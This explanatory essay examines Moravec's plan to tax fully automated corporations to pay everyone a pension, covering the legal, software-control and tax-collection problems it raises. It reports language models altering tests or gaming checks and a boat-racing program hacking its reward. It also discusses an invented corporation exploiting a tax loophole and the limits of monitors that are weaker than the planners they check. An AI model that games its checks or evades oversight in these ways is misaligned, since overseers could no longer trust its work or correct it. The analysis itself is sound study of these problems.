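# Hans Moravec's proposal to bind fully automated corporations by law and tax them to support humanity

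## What did Moravec propose, and how did he argue for it?

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who helped establish the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. In the 1990s he developed a plan for how people could live in an economy that no longer needed their labour. Companies in which machines do all the work, research and management (fully automated corporations, or "robot corporations") would still have to obey human laws and would pay taxes. Governments would use the money to give everyone an income from birth. Moravec called this income a pension, and "universal pension" is a fair name for it. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, describes the plan in the fifth chapter, "The Age of Robots". Oxford University Press released the book in late 1998 with a 1999 publication date.

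Moravec came to the question through his work on robots. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile of him in Wired, describes how he built a toy robot from scrap metal at the age of ten and later spent most of a decade teaching a machine to cross a room. By 1979 the machine reached its goal three times out of four and took five hours to cover 90 feet. Computers could already prove theorems and play good games of checkers. Moravec concluded that reasoning was easier to automate than seeing and moving, which evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years and which needed far more computing power than any robot then had.

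He expected robots to gain that power in four steps of about ten years each, roughly in the order in which animal minds evolved. In *The Age of Robots*, an essay with the same title as the later chapter, Moravec (1993) predicted that the first generation, from 2000 to 2010, would have the brain power of a reptile and run fixed programs. Robots of the 2010s would learn from success and failure, as a small mammal does. Those of the 2020s would rehearse a task in an internal simulation of the world before trying it. In the 2030s, a fourth generation would reason about the simulation and turn a general instruction, such as Moravec's example "earn a living", into a detailed plan. A company could then replace its staff from the bottom up. In Platt's account, robots would take over the assembly lines first, then bookkeeping, product design and planning, and finally management. Moravec told Platt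 that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

Moravec had changed his forecast before. In the *Preface* to the book, Moravec (1998) recalled arguing in 1978 that a crash programme might reach humanlike performance in as little as ten years. In 1988 he put it forty years off, on a computer costing ten thousand dollars, and in 1998 it was still forty years off, on one costing a thousand. His estimate of the human brain's computing power had also grown. In 1993 he scaled up a comparison between the retina and computer-vision programs to get ten trillion operations per second for the whole brain. The book's figure is a hundred trillion, according to Case (2000) in *Progress in Robotics*, a review for the newsletter of an applied mathematics society. The proposal requires only that machines overtake people in every job while people still make the laws, so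 it does not depend on the year this happens.

### From lost wages to a tax on companies

Moravec explained his economic reasoning most fully in the 1993 essay. He later revised it into a chapter, but the steps below follow the essay.

Moravec began with the industrial revolution, when factories destroyed cottage industries and made their owners rich, while millions of displaced home workers competed for too few jobs. A political settlement eventually spread the gains by halving labourers' hours, so employers needed more workers and wages rose. Moravec did not think this remedy could work again, because once cheap and capable robots displace labour almost everywhere, the average working day would have to fall to practically nothing to keep everyone usefully employed.

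Moravec accepted the usual reply that people will move into services, and pictured a time when almost all humans work to amuse other humans while robots grow the food and make the goods. He thought much work was already of this kind, and listed government bureaucracy, cosmetic medicine, mass entertainment and (a joke at his own expense) speculative writing. But he argued that these service jobs depend on wages from farming and manufacturing. A hairdresser can buy bread because somebody in the bread business pays for haircuts, and the money returns to the bread business when the hairdresser buys the bread. Robots earn no wages and will not, as Moravec put it, "engage in frivolous consumption", so less money reaches service workers as the human workforce in the primary industries shrinks. Prices of basic goods fall, but incomes fall too, and in what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme" the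 robots fill warehouses with goods that no human can buy.

Moravec gave no equations, but the accounting is simple. Service providers as a group can spend no more on food and manufactured goods than people with income from those industries spend on services. If those industries stop paying wages, this limit falls to whatever their owners choose to spend on services.

Moravec argued that total automation would not bring economic collapse, because companies would still have owners. A company can replace its workers with something more efficient, he observed, but under present law it cannot replace its shareholders, who keep collecting dividends until they sell. They would go on buying services, so a little money would reach everyone else. The result would be a society of heirs and tradespeople, which Moravec compared to classical and feudal society, with robots in place of slaves or serfs and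 capital in place of land. Between the lords and the serfs, a class of townspeople survived largely by serving the privileged. The best placed sold directly to the gentry, and a larger number lived less well by trading with one another.

Moravec expected the commoners of the future to have more free time, better communications and more democracy than people had in 1993. He thought it unlikely that they would put up with "a minority of non-working hereditary capitalists", and predicted that they would vote to change the system. His argument depends on this prediction more than on any other step, because nothing in the economics forces the owners to share. He supported the prediction with the record of the social democracies, which had tended to raise the incomes of the poorest as high as the economy could bear.

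Moravec proposed to distribute the money through Social Security. The system moves income from people now working to people now retired, although the United States government presented it as a fund in which workers saved for their own retirement. Moravec expected that it would soon need a subsidy from general taxes, because too few workers would be left to support the large generation born after the Second World War. If Congress kept enlarging that subsidy and paid for it with corporate taxes on the robot industries, the money would return to the population as pension payments. Gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth would extend those payments to most people. The plan's attraction is that each step would look modest, since it would change only an age limit and a budget line in a programme that voters know. Moravec granted that governments could hand out the money under another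 name, but he liked the symbolism of a pension, since he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

The pension also restores the flow of money. Taxes fund pensions, pensioners buy from the companies, and the companies use that income to pay the next year's taxes. Moravec wrote that by the middle of the twenty-first century, taxation would be a robot company's biggest expense, and most of its income would come from human customers. Ordinary goods would be too cheap to earn much, so companies would have to keep inventing new products to attract buyers and pay their taxes. Moravec counted on rules in the companies' own software, and on punishment, to keep companies in the arrangement.

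### The free-market passage in the book

But companies that cannot sell to humans need not fill warehouses with goods for them. They can switch to supplying other companies, which still need metal, electricity and land. Such an economy could run without human customers.

In the book Moravec took up something close to that case. The passage is best known from Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, which reproduced three paragraphs of it in Wired. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two American continents, Moravec wrote, placental mammals from the north needed only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the marsupials of the south. He argued that superior robots would affect humans in the same way in a "completely free marketplace". Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy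 and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people who could not afford the necessities of life would be "squeezed out of existence".

Moravec saw "probably some breathing room" for humans, because no actual economy is a completely free market. Governments compel people and firms to do things that the market would not, above all through taxation. He wrote that this power, if used with judgement, could keep humans "in high style" on what robots produce, "perhaps for a long while".

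Moravec's 1993 essay and his book describe opposite price changes, so the tax serves a different purpose in each. In the essay, the price of basic products plummets until a little money would be enough to eat well, but people have no income at all. The tax spreads wealth that would otherwise stay with a few families. In the book, the price of raw inputs climbs until even people with some money cannot afford to live, and the tax keeps alive those who would otherwise be outbid by far richer buyers. The two accounts can be reconciled, since robots might make manufacturing nearly free while bidding up the price of the land and energy it uses.

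The later argument is stronger because it does not require robots to produce for customers who have no money. But its comparison of humans with extinct marsupials overlooks the fact that some humans own property. Someone who owns farmland or a mine grows richer when robot industries bid up its price, so the first people to suffer are those who have nothing to sell except their work. The 1993 essay had made this difference clear with its lords and commoners.

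Joy presented the passage as support for a pessimistic argument about machines by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and called it a "textbook dystopia". This is only partly fair, because the third paragraph offers taxation as the way to avoid the dystopia. But Joy read the book correctly about the long run. In his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec promised humanity "a comfortable retirement before we fade away", and thought that "tame" superintelligences could be induced to support people "for a while".

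### How the text changed from 1991 to 1998

Moravec added the pension to his forecast later. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) already described the four generations of robots, and machines that run the companies and do the research. Its only comment on how people would live was that production could move into the solar system and leave behind "a nature preserve subsidized from space". It did not include a tax or a pension, and Moravec did not explain why anyone in space would keep paying the subsidy. The 1993 essay added a mechanism for funding it.

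At about the same time, Moravec was drafting a book titled *The Age of Mind*, which Bantam Books planned to publish early in 1994. Blair, who had read the draft, asked him about the pension plan in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. His answer differs slightly from the essay. Social Security would first retire workers whom automation had shut out of the job market, starting with the oldest, and the retirement age would gradually fall to birth. Moravec also explained more fully than elsewhere why he had come to accept redistribution. Unions had once spread the benefits of new technology by spreading the work among more workers, but he thought this solution had "run out of steam". That left the kind of redistribution practised by socialist societies, which he accepted "despite my free-market reflexes" because he saw no point in giving people strong incentives to work harder when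 their best efforts were no match for the machines. For poorer countries, he wanted international rules requiring robot companies that settled there to pay taxes to the local population.

*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), a talk from May 1994, shortens the argument. It leaves out the feudal comparison and calls the Social Security route "an easy change". In 1995 Moravec summarized the plan for Platt, who had asked how an economy could flourish when all its consumers were penniless. "We'll levy a tax on corporations," Moravec said, and "distribute the money to everyone as lifetime social-security payments." He also gave a reason that the essay leaves implicit: industry already supports retired people, and as it grows more efficient it can support people from an earlier age.

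The book was eventually published by Oxford rather than Bantam, and *The Age of Mind* had become the title of its sixth chapter. The fifth chapter kept the title of the 1993 essay and at least one of its subheadings, "The Short Run", where the passage about marsupials now appears. Much of the wording had changed. In the 1993 essay, the voters' main task was "ensuring that robot industries continue to support them". In 1994 Moravec wrote of the need to keep automated companies "cooperating", and the book, as Joy quotes it, has "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries". Another sentence survives in both versions because Blumberg copied the later one into *Hans Moravec's ROBOT*, his course notes from Brown University. In the essay Moravec would let "earth-bound humanity" improve its biology "within broad human bounds"; in the book he would let "anyone" do so within "broad biological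 bounds".

The pension stayed essentially the same. *We, robots?* (Dewdney, 1999), a review in the Toronto newspaper The Globe and Mail, reported a tax on robot corporations that pays most humans generous pensions from birth. Dewdney found this "a more bureaucratic Moravec" than the one in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Case described an image of the world's workforce as a triangle with the low-paid majority at the base, where robots enter from below and push people up and finally out through the top. Apart from the free-market passage, the most important addition is a forecast, which Dewdney also reported, that competition will in time drive out companies that pay their owners. In 1993 Moravec had relied on those payments to keep some money circulating.

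### Earlier proposals

Others had made the same diagnosis and proposed an income for all before Moravec. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American academics and activists, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. They argued that computers joined to automatic machinery would produce more and more goods with less and less labour, so jobs could no longer be the main way people got the money to buy those goods. They asked for an adequate income for every individual and family as a matter of right. Nearly thirty years later, Moravec gave a similar account of how money would stop flowing back to consumers.

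In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) had argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He found it odd that people feared this, since most would probably rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs, and he attributed the fear to one economic and one psychological cause. Moravec also welcomed the end of toil and added a way to pay people afterwards.

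In the 1993 essay, Moravec named James Albus as his predecessor. Albus, who headed the automation division of the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, wanted to give all citizens stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Most people would live on the income from their stock, and those who squandered their stock could work for others. Moravec dated the suggestion to the early 1980s, which is probably too late, because Albus had already written on the subject in *The Economics of the Robot Revolution* (1975). That piece appeared in Analog, the science fiction magazine that published Moravec's first forecast three years later.

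Albus and Moravec wanted the same result by different legal means. Albus's plan would give citizens shares in a trust. These are property, so Moravec's remark that owners remain owners unless they sell applies to them. Moravec's plan would give citizens a pension, which lasts only as long as voters keep the tax in force. But a pension doesn't require buying or seizing companies, and recipients can't gamble it away. When Moravec compared the two plans in 1993, the only reason he gave for preferring his own was that Social Security already existed. The book's forecast about owners provides a better reason. If competition destroys the companies that pay dividends, Albus's trusts would hold shares that yield nothing, and only a tax that binds every company equally could still raise money from companies.

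## How were automated corporations to be kept within human law?

A tax on every company raises money only if the companies pay it, and Moravec expected these companies to be far cleverer than the people taxing them. Corporations, he wrote in the 1993 essay, already share some legal rights with people, most importantly the rights to own property and enter into contracts. But they have no right to life. Competitors can drive them out of business, and creditors or a court can close them down. The state can also fine them or restrict their operations, even if they have no human staff to imprison or execute. Moravec therefore saw no need for a new branch of law. He expected "future editions of existing laws" to cover companies run by machines, provided that lawmakers could also regulate the companies' software.

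Moravec repeated this scheme almost word for word in his 1994 talk and in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995). The idea also appears in the book, which Joy quoted as calling for laws that would make the robot industries "nice". Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, a review column in Analog, described the book's robots as "programmed to be happy slaves". The essays explain how the programming was supposed to work.

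### Punishing a company with no staff

Moravec's legal premise is sound but limited. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers later built a similar argument on it in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He pointed out that a corporation has goals, makes plans and acts on them, so it already meets a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent. But he thought the term "legal person" was misleading and preferred "legal agent", because a corporation cannot feel pain, fear, shame or guilt. Shame keeps many people honest when no police are near, but a corporation has only the penalty to consider, and Kuipers noted that some corporations treat legal penalties as part of the cost of doing business.

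Suppose a fraud would earn a company $10 million and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting it. A company that cares only about profit will commit the fraud unless the fine exceeds $50 million. If better software cuts the chance of detection to one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $1 billion. As detection becomes less likely, the necessary fine eventually exceeds the value of everything the company owns, and raising it further has no effect.

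Dissolution is the heaviest penalty on Moravec's list, but it may have little effect either. New corporations are easy to set up, as Kuipers observed, and corporations can split, merge and own one another. If a court dissolves a company managed entirely by a program, another copy of the program can run a new company, perhaps with assets that the old one transferred before it was dissolved.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki made a more pessimistic version of this argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). LoPucki built on work by Shawn Bayern, who had shown how someone could put a computer program in sole control of an American limited liability company. LoPucki expected companies with no human controllers to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they charter, so they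 could not identify those with no human controller. A company facing strict rules in one place could also re-register in another.

This is a serious problem for Moravec's first safeguard, but less so for the companies that mattered most to his plan. He expected the first fully automated companies to evolve from existing firms, on known industrial sites, and to earn their income from physical assets. A government can find and seize assets such as a steelworks. LoPucki's worst cases are companies with hidden controllers and little to seize, which would have funded few pensions in any case.

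Seizing the steelworks might still take force, which Moravec assumed the state would buy from other robot companies. The arrangement therefore works only if some companies obey without being forced.

### Law inside the software

Moravec proposed writing the law into the goals of the program that runs the company. He took the design from his forecast of household robots. From the second generation onward, he thought, a robot would contain small programs called conditioning modules, separate from the programs that do the work. One module might mark an action down after a collision, and another might mark it up when a job went especially fast. Together they would determine the robot's likes and dislikes.

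A robot corporation would have the same structure on a larger scale. Powerful reasoning and simulation modules would work out what the company could do and what would happen if it did. Much simpler modules, or a set of axioms, would score those outcomes as good or bad. Lawmakers would regulate the scoring but not the reasoning and simulation. Moravec wanted them to require an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, perhaps "the entire body of corporate law", including human rights and antitrust provisions.

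Asimov's laws come from his robot stories. Roger Clarke, who has written on their use in real machines, says most later science fiction accepts them openly or by implication. Under the laws, a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Asimov ranked his laws strictly, whereas Moravec asked for "appropriate relative weightings to resolve conflicts".

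Let P be the profit the company expects from a plan, V the seriousness of any law-breaking in it, as the legal module measures it, and w the weight that lawmakers attach to the law. The company picks the plan with the highest value of

P − wV.

If w is finite, an illegal plan still scores higher than a legal one whenever it adds more than wV to profit. The built-in law then works like a fine that the company charges itself. Its great advantage over a real fine is that detection is almost certain, because the company cannot hide its plans from its own scoring module. Making w infinite would restore Asimov's strict ranking, but then the smallest breach would rule out any plan, however beneficial. If two legal requirements conflicted, such as a court order to hand over records and a privacy law forbidding it, the company could not act at all. Moravec had good reason to choose weights, though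 he did not say who would work them out or how.

Moravec was confident that companies built this way would obey gladly. He wrote that enslaving a human takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance because the enslaver has to overcome the human's inherited needs. A robot inherits no such needs and "can be constructed to enjoy the role". He gave the worker castes of social insects and self-sacrificing mothers as examples from nature. Robot corporations would have "no desire to cheat" and would be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

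The insects are a weaker example than they look, because natural selection produced their self-sacrifice by favouring behaviour that helped their relatives to reproduce, whereas selection among companies favours the ones that survive. Kuipers argued that this pressure gives corporations a drive to survive, even though a newly designed robot need not have one. A company that shuts itself down over a legal doubt loses its customers to rivals that interpret the law more loosely. Moravec relied on competition to keep improving the machines, but his design can survive that competition only if every company has the same built-in law with the same weights, since any company with a weaker version would have an advantage.

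By the time the book came out, he was describing the aim more broadly. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he called machines "tame" if "their most basic motivation is to support us". This requires more than obeying the law, because a machine with that motivation would also avoid legal acts that harmed people. But it would have to decide for itself what counts as support, whereas a written code would leave less to its judgment.

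### Police clauses and Platt's objection

Moravec did not expect built-in law to work every time. An accident, an unforeseen interaction or human malice could still produce a rogue company with "superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals". He therefore wanted every company's core laws to include police clauses requiring it to join the others in acting against an outlaw company. They would first refuse to supply the outlaw with electricity, parts or transport, without which even a highly intelligent company would not last long. If that failed, they would use force.

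Antitrust rules would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large divide into competing parts, so that no rogue company could hold out against the rest. Moravec also wanted built-in limits on the powers that companies could sell to people, because a malicious customer with the right machine might do as much damage as a rogue company.

In a 1999 interview with Wired News, Moravec added another check, an independently certified "watchdog" program. Outside certification would mean that a company was no longer the only judge of its own software, but the watchdog would have to be able to follow the company's plans. A program simple enough for people to certify with confidence may not be able to follow the plans of a superhuman intelligence, and one as capable as the planner would be about as hard to certify as the company.

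Charles Platt had identified the weakness in this scheme in 1995, in an exchange kept in Elon University's database of technology predictions. He asked whether robots would exploit loopholes in their instructions, as businesses do with federal regulations, and whether they would steal from each other and cheat on their taxes. Moravec replied that a malfunction might produce a rogue corporation, and described the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that these clauses were a second layer of rules, needed only because robots had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that everything would depend on how people created it and that writing the corporate laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does".

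Platt's objection holds if the companies share the same flaws, but not if their flaws are independent. A second set of rules is useful if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose there are ten companies, each with a one in a hundred chance of a flaw that makes it ignore its built-in law. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in a hundred billion billion, and there will nearly always be law-abiding companies to act against one that breaks the law. If all ten run the same government-approved legal module, which also contains the police clauses, a flaw in the module affects all of them, and the chance that they fail together is one in a hundred.

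Antitrust rules help less than Moravec supposed, because the companies created by a split may all run the same software. Having several independent teams write the legal module in different ways would be safest, but it would make it harder to give every company the same weights, as fair competition seemed to require.

### A lawful way to avoid the tax

Moravec's reply to Platt addressed companies that malfunction but didn't answer the question about loopholes. He had considered loopholes in the 1993 essay, where he admitted that robot corporations might find "creative interpretations of the laws". He proposed a period of tuning, in which people would adjust the built-in law until companies followed its intended spirit.

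Much depends on the tuning, as an invented example shows. A fully automated corporation is built to maximise profit after tax and to obey the tax code. It makes $100 million a year and owes 40 per cent, which leaves $60 million. The code also exempts every new company from tax in its first year, to help small businesses get started. The corporation's planning module finds that it can close every December and reopen every January as a new company. It has no staff to rehire, so the change costs only $1 million, and it keeps $99 million while filing truthful tax returns.

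The corporation has broken no law, so the state has nothing to punish. The legal module sets V to zero, and increasing w makes no difference. Threatening to dissolve the corporation would not deter it, because it already dissolves itself every year. The police clauses do not apply, since it is not an outlaw, and its competitors are more likely to copy the scheme than to suppress it. The antitrust rules could make things worse, because splitting a large company would create several new ones, each with a tax-free year. A watchdog that checks returns against the tax code would find nothing wrong, but one that tracked each business's tax payments from year to year would detect the drop from $40 million to nothing and could alert a human.

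Once officials see what is happening, they can tune the legal module to treat a reopened company as the old one, but the planning module will then search for the next gap. Moravec wrote that the theorem-proving programs that would plan for his robots would find a solution of whatever "subtlety and deviousness is required", if one existed. He meant jobs like assembling a machine from a design, but a tax code is also a set of statements from which a planner can work out what is permitted.

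The tuning would probably never end, because voters would keep changing the tax laws and companies would keep inventing products and ways of doing business that nobody had in mind when the law was written. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the synopsis of his 1998 book, Moravec writes that tame superintelligences need "diligent maintenance", which is closer to what the job would require. Some of this maintenance could be done before a company opened. Moravec had suggested screening new conditioning modules in simulation, because they would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately" and might endanger the people testing them. He didn't extend this idea to corporations, but a simulated economy would be a sensible place to look for faults, such as a company closing every December.

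American courts can also disregard a transaction that has no real purpose apart from saving tax. If the built-in law included that principle, the yearly reopening would count as a violation. But the scoring module would then have to determine why the company was reopening, which takes almost as much understanding as devising the scheme. Moravec's design relied on the scoring modules being much simpler than the planners they control. A simple module can apply a fixed rule, but it is likely to miss a scheme that follows the law's wording but defeats its purpose.

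### Can AI systems follow the law?

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. Earlier scholars had mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that this is no longer necessary because current language models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. The scholars would place legal duties directly on the AI agents, much as Moravec wanted to put the whole of corporate law into a company's goals.

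A system that can read a statute can also read the debates and court rulings around it, so it could recognise that legislators did not intend a tax holiday every January. But O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with a human who orders an AI agent to do something illegal, and refusal is a good answer to that. In Moravec's company, the pressure to cheat comes from the company's own goal of making money, so nobody has to give such an order.

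A system can understand a rule and still break it. Language models that write code can understand instructions, yet some have altered the tests meant to check their work or written code that passes the tests without solving the problem. These models cheat without being told to, while pursuing the goal they were given, as the corporation in the example does when it avoids its tax.

Much simpler programs do it too. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described one that played a boat-racing video game, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

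The language models' cheating cannot show that Moravec's design would fail, because their developers shape their behaviour through training and do not put the law in a separate module. The boat program is closer to his design, because a simple score judged a more complicated program, which exploited the difference between scoring well and racing well. Even an agent that cheated in only one task in a hundred would have about a 63 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, and a large corporation makes far more than 100 decisions. If its software were no more reliable than this, the police clauses would have to deal with frequent small offences by nearly every company, including those doing the policing.

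## Could the tax be collected, and would it support everyone?

Suppose the built-in law worked and every company paid what it owed. With a tax rate t, total taxable profit Π and a population N, each person would receive a yearly pension of

tΠ ÷ N.

A 25 per cent tax on annual profits of $4 trillion, divided among 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, would give each person a pension of about $2,900 a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Corporate Profits* puts actual American profits at an annual rate of $4.71 trillion for the second quarter of 2026, and *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports a further rise of $206 billion. The new total of about $4.9 trillion would raise the pension to about $3,600. Even that is probably too high, because taxable profit is usually lower than the bureau's figure, since tax law often lets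 companies write off equipment faster than it wears out.

A pension of $30,000 for everyone would cost $10.2 trillion a year. To raise that much from a 50 per cent tax on profits, companies would need to make $20.4 trillion, about four times what American companies make now. Annual output is about $33 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026), so profits would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to 62 per cent. Total automation could achieve this without any economic growth, since companies would keep the money they now pay in wages.

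Before then, the tax would support far fewer people. If the government spent the money on nothing else, a 25 per cent tax on present profits would pay $30,000 a year to 41 million people, fewer than already draw Social Security. This is a good reason to lower the retirement age gradually, as Moravec proposed, but profits would still have to rise as quickly as people lost their jobs.

### What the companies would pay

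Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which people consume 60 and companies invest 40. If people have no wages, dividends or loans, the pension must cover everything they consume, so the pension and the taxes that pay for it must each be 60. Companies receive 60 from people and 40 from one another, and they spend 60 on tax and 40 on investment.

Moravec says that taxation would be a robot company's biggest expense and that most of its income would come from human customers. The first claim follows from the second because, in this economy, companies pay as much in tax as they receive from human customers. If people consumed only 20, companies would pay 20 in tax and invest 80, and both claims would be wrong.

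The tax rate would have to be higher than 60 per cent, because companies can deduct some of their costs. If 20 of the 40 they invest replaces worn-out machines, their profit is 80 and the tax takes 75 per cent of it. If the law let them deduct all their investment at once, profit would be 60 and the rate 100 per cent. Companies as a group would gain nothing from their human customers, since they would pay 60 in tax and then supply goods to get it back. Each company would still want to sell to people, but only to raise money for its own tax bill.

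A government could also tax less now and let the companies grow, to collect more later. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out the best tax rate for an economy in which AI systems own all the capital and people live entirely on the tax. In their simplest case, the government should take a fixed share of the capital each year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent.

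If the capital is 100 and grows to 120 in a year, after the AI systems have spent what they want on their own goals, a 4 per cent tax takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2. If the government instead took all 20 of the growth every year, people would receive much more at first, but the capital would stay at 100. Under the 4 per cent tax, the yearly payment passes 20 in the twelfth year and keeps rising.

The best rate depends on how willing people are to wait. Under an assumption that Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, it rises to about 11 per cent, because people who expect to be rich later want more of the money now. The tax then takes nearly 13 of the 20, more than the companies keep to grow with. Moravec's description of taxation as the biggest expense is reasonable under that assumption, but not under the first one, where the tax takes only a quarter of the growth.

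### Companies that make no profit

A profit tax raises nothing from a company that loses money, even if its products automate other people's work. Suppose a software company sells a program that does the work of thousands of accountants, but spends so much on computing that it loses $500 million a year. Some of that spending may become profit for its suppliers, which a government could tax. But workers stop paying tax on their wages as soon as such software replaces them, while the company that sells it may owe no profit tax for years.

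Korinek and Lockwood calculated the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of output that goes to capital, and ε measures how far people cut their hours when the tax takes more of their pay. With ε at 0.5, the limit is half of output when capital's share is a third, roughly its present level, and less than a tenth of output when that share reaches 90 per cent.

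Economists often recommend taxing only rents, the returns above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, because such a tax does not discourage investment. But Korinek and Lockwood point out that the government would then have to treat losses the same way as gains. At a 25 per cent rate, it would owe the software company $125 million for the year.

Moravec's forecast about owners makes the problem worse. In Dewdney's account of the book, companies that "squander resources by paying their owners" lose to those that do not, and capitalism ends within a century. The arithmetic behind this is plausible. Suppose two companies start at the same size and each earn 20 per cent a year on their capital. If one pays a quarter of its earnings to shareholders and the other reinvests everything, the second will be more than eight times as large as the first after 50 years.

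A company that reinvests all its earnings and can deduct the investment has no taxable profit. So if Moravec was right about owners, a profit tax with that deduction would stop raising money just when people had nothing else to live on. The tax would have to apply to what companies own or produce, even if they showed no profit. Korinek and Lockwood think existing corporate taxes could be a starting point, although these are now designed to exempt the ordinary return on investment, which the new tax would have to cover.

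### Regions that undercut one another

Companies can also move to regions with lower tax rates. For example, two regions that each tax a base of 100 at 40 per cent raise 40 each. If one cuts its rate to 30 per cent and draws 160 of the combined base of 200, it raises 48 and its neighbour raises 16, so the total falls from 80 to 64. If the neighbour then cuts its rate to 30 per cent too and the companies spread out evenly again, each region raises 30 instead of the original 40.

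Moravec expected large countries to matter less and small communities, which he called tribes, to collect and share out more of the tax. He wrote that tribes that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away and learn "modesty of expectation", as earlier tribes did when they overburdened their ecology. The comparison is misleading because overhunting takes more than the land can supply, whereas a 40 per cent tax rate is sustainable until a neighbour sets a lower one. Lowering taxes makes this worse, because each cut gives other regions a reason to cut theirs. Such competition might begin with less developed countries, which Moravec suggested could catch up by offering robot industries a site and raw materials "at lower tax cost", without needing a trained population.

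Full automation would make capital easier to move. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell explained that investors seldom need to move a factory, because they can build the next one somewhere else. If two countries start with equal capital and all new investment goes to the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade when capital earns 5 per cent a year. At 100 per cent, it will take a year. Tax havens have small economies today because they have few workers, so other countries lose little by punishing them. A haven full of robot factories could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

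Governments already have one remedy, a minimum tax. Under rules negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, multinationals with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent wherever they operate. If one country charges less, another can collect the difference, so countries gain little by setting a lower rate.

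The tax is raising money in places that used to compete on low rates. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost...* (The Irish Times, 2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave, according to *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026). Speck asked whether governments would now compete through tax incentives and looser regulation instead.

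The rules also have a gap where Moravec's plan would need them most. In June 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the provisions that let other countries collect the difference when profits are taxed below the minimum rate. Clausing's *The future of US international corporate tax reform* proposes bringing American corporate tax closer to what other countries could do together. But even a minimum that covered everyone would leave countries a lot of room to undercut one another. A 15 per cent tax on present American profits would provide each American with about $2,200 a year.

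Taxing sales where the customers live would remove companies' reason to move. If people in each region buy 100 worth of goods, a 40 per cent sales tax raises 40 in each, wherever the factories are. Governments have not settled how to apply this to digital companies, and Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that they have asked the OECD to plan further work. Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing consumption for as long as people own the companies. They argue that a steady consumption tax takes the same share of an owner's money whether the owner spends it now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving.

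But a sales tax cannot support people who have no other income. If they spend their whole pension P, a tax that takes a share s of their spending raises sP, which is less than P unless the tax takes everything. The difference has to come from owners spending their dividends, and there would be no such owners if Moravec's forecast came true. A company could also avoid the tax by selling only to other companies, the opposite of what he wanted.

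None of these arrangements would share the money between countries. If the United States taxed its companies' present profits at 25 per cent and divided the revenue among the world's eight billion people, each would get about $150 a year. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to have more trouble catching up after full automation, because these countries have grown by making better use of their labour, which would no longer be worth much.

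### Why a larger pension may buy less energy

Money is also a poor measure of what the pension would provide. In the economy that produces 100, people do 60 per cent of the spending. If the supply of energy is fixed, and people and companies spend the same fraction of their budgets on it, people get 60 per cent of the energy. If the economy then grows to 1,000 while the total paid in pensions triples to 180, people's share of both spending and energy falls to 18 per cent, so their pensions buy less than a third of the energy they used to.

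Land works in the same way. Manufactured goods might become so cheap that pensioners appeared well off by an official price index, even as they moved into smaller homes and turned down the heating. The rising prices described in the book's free-market passage could therefore hurt people who already had a pension.

Governments could prevent this by fixing pensions as a share of total output, so that human spending kept up with the companies'. They could also tax land and natural resources, which would bring in more money as robot industries bid up the prices. Such a tax also avoids the competition between regions, because owners cannot move land to another country, and it does not reduce the supply of land. Korinek and Lockwood would extend the tax to other things in fixed supply, such as radio frequencies and orbital slots for satellites.

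Trammell and Patel object that only about 5 per cent of the world's income comes from natural resources, and a tax on them cannot take more than that without making land worthless to own. Five per cent of American output is $1.65 trillion, or about $4,900 a person. That is more than a 25 per cent profit tax would raise today, but only a sixth of $30,000.

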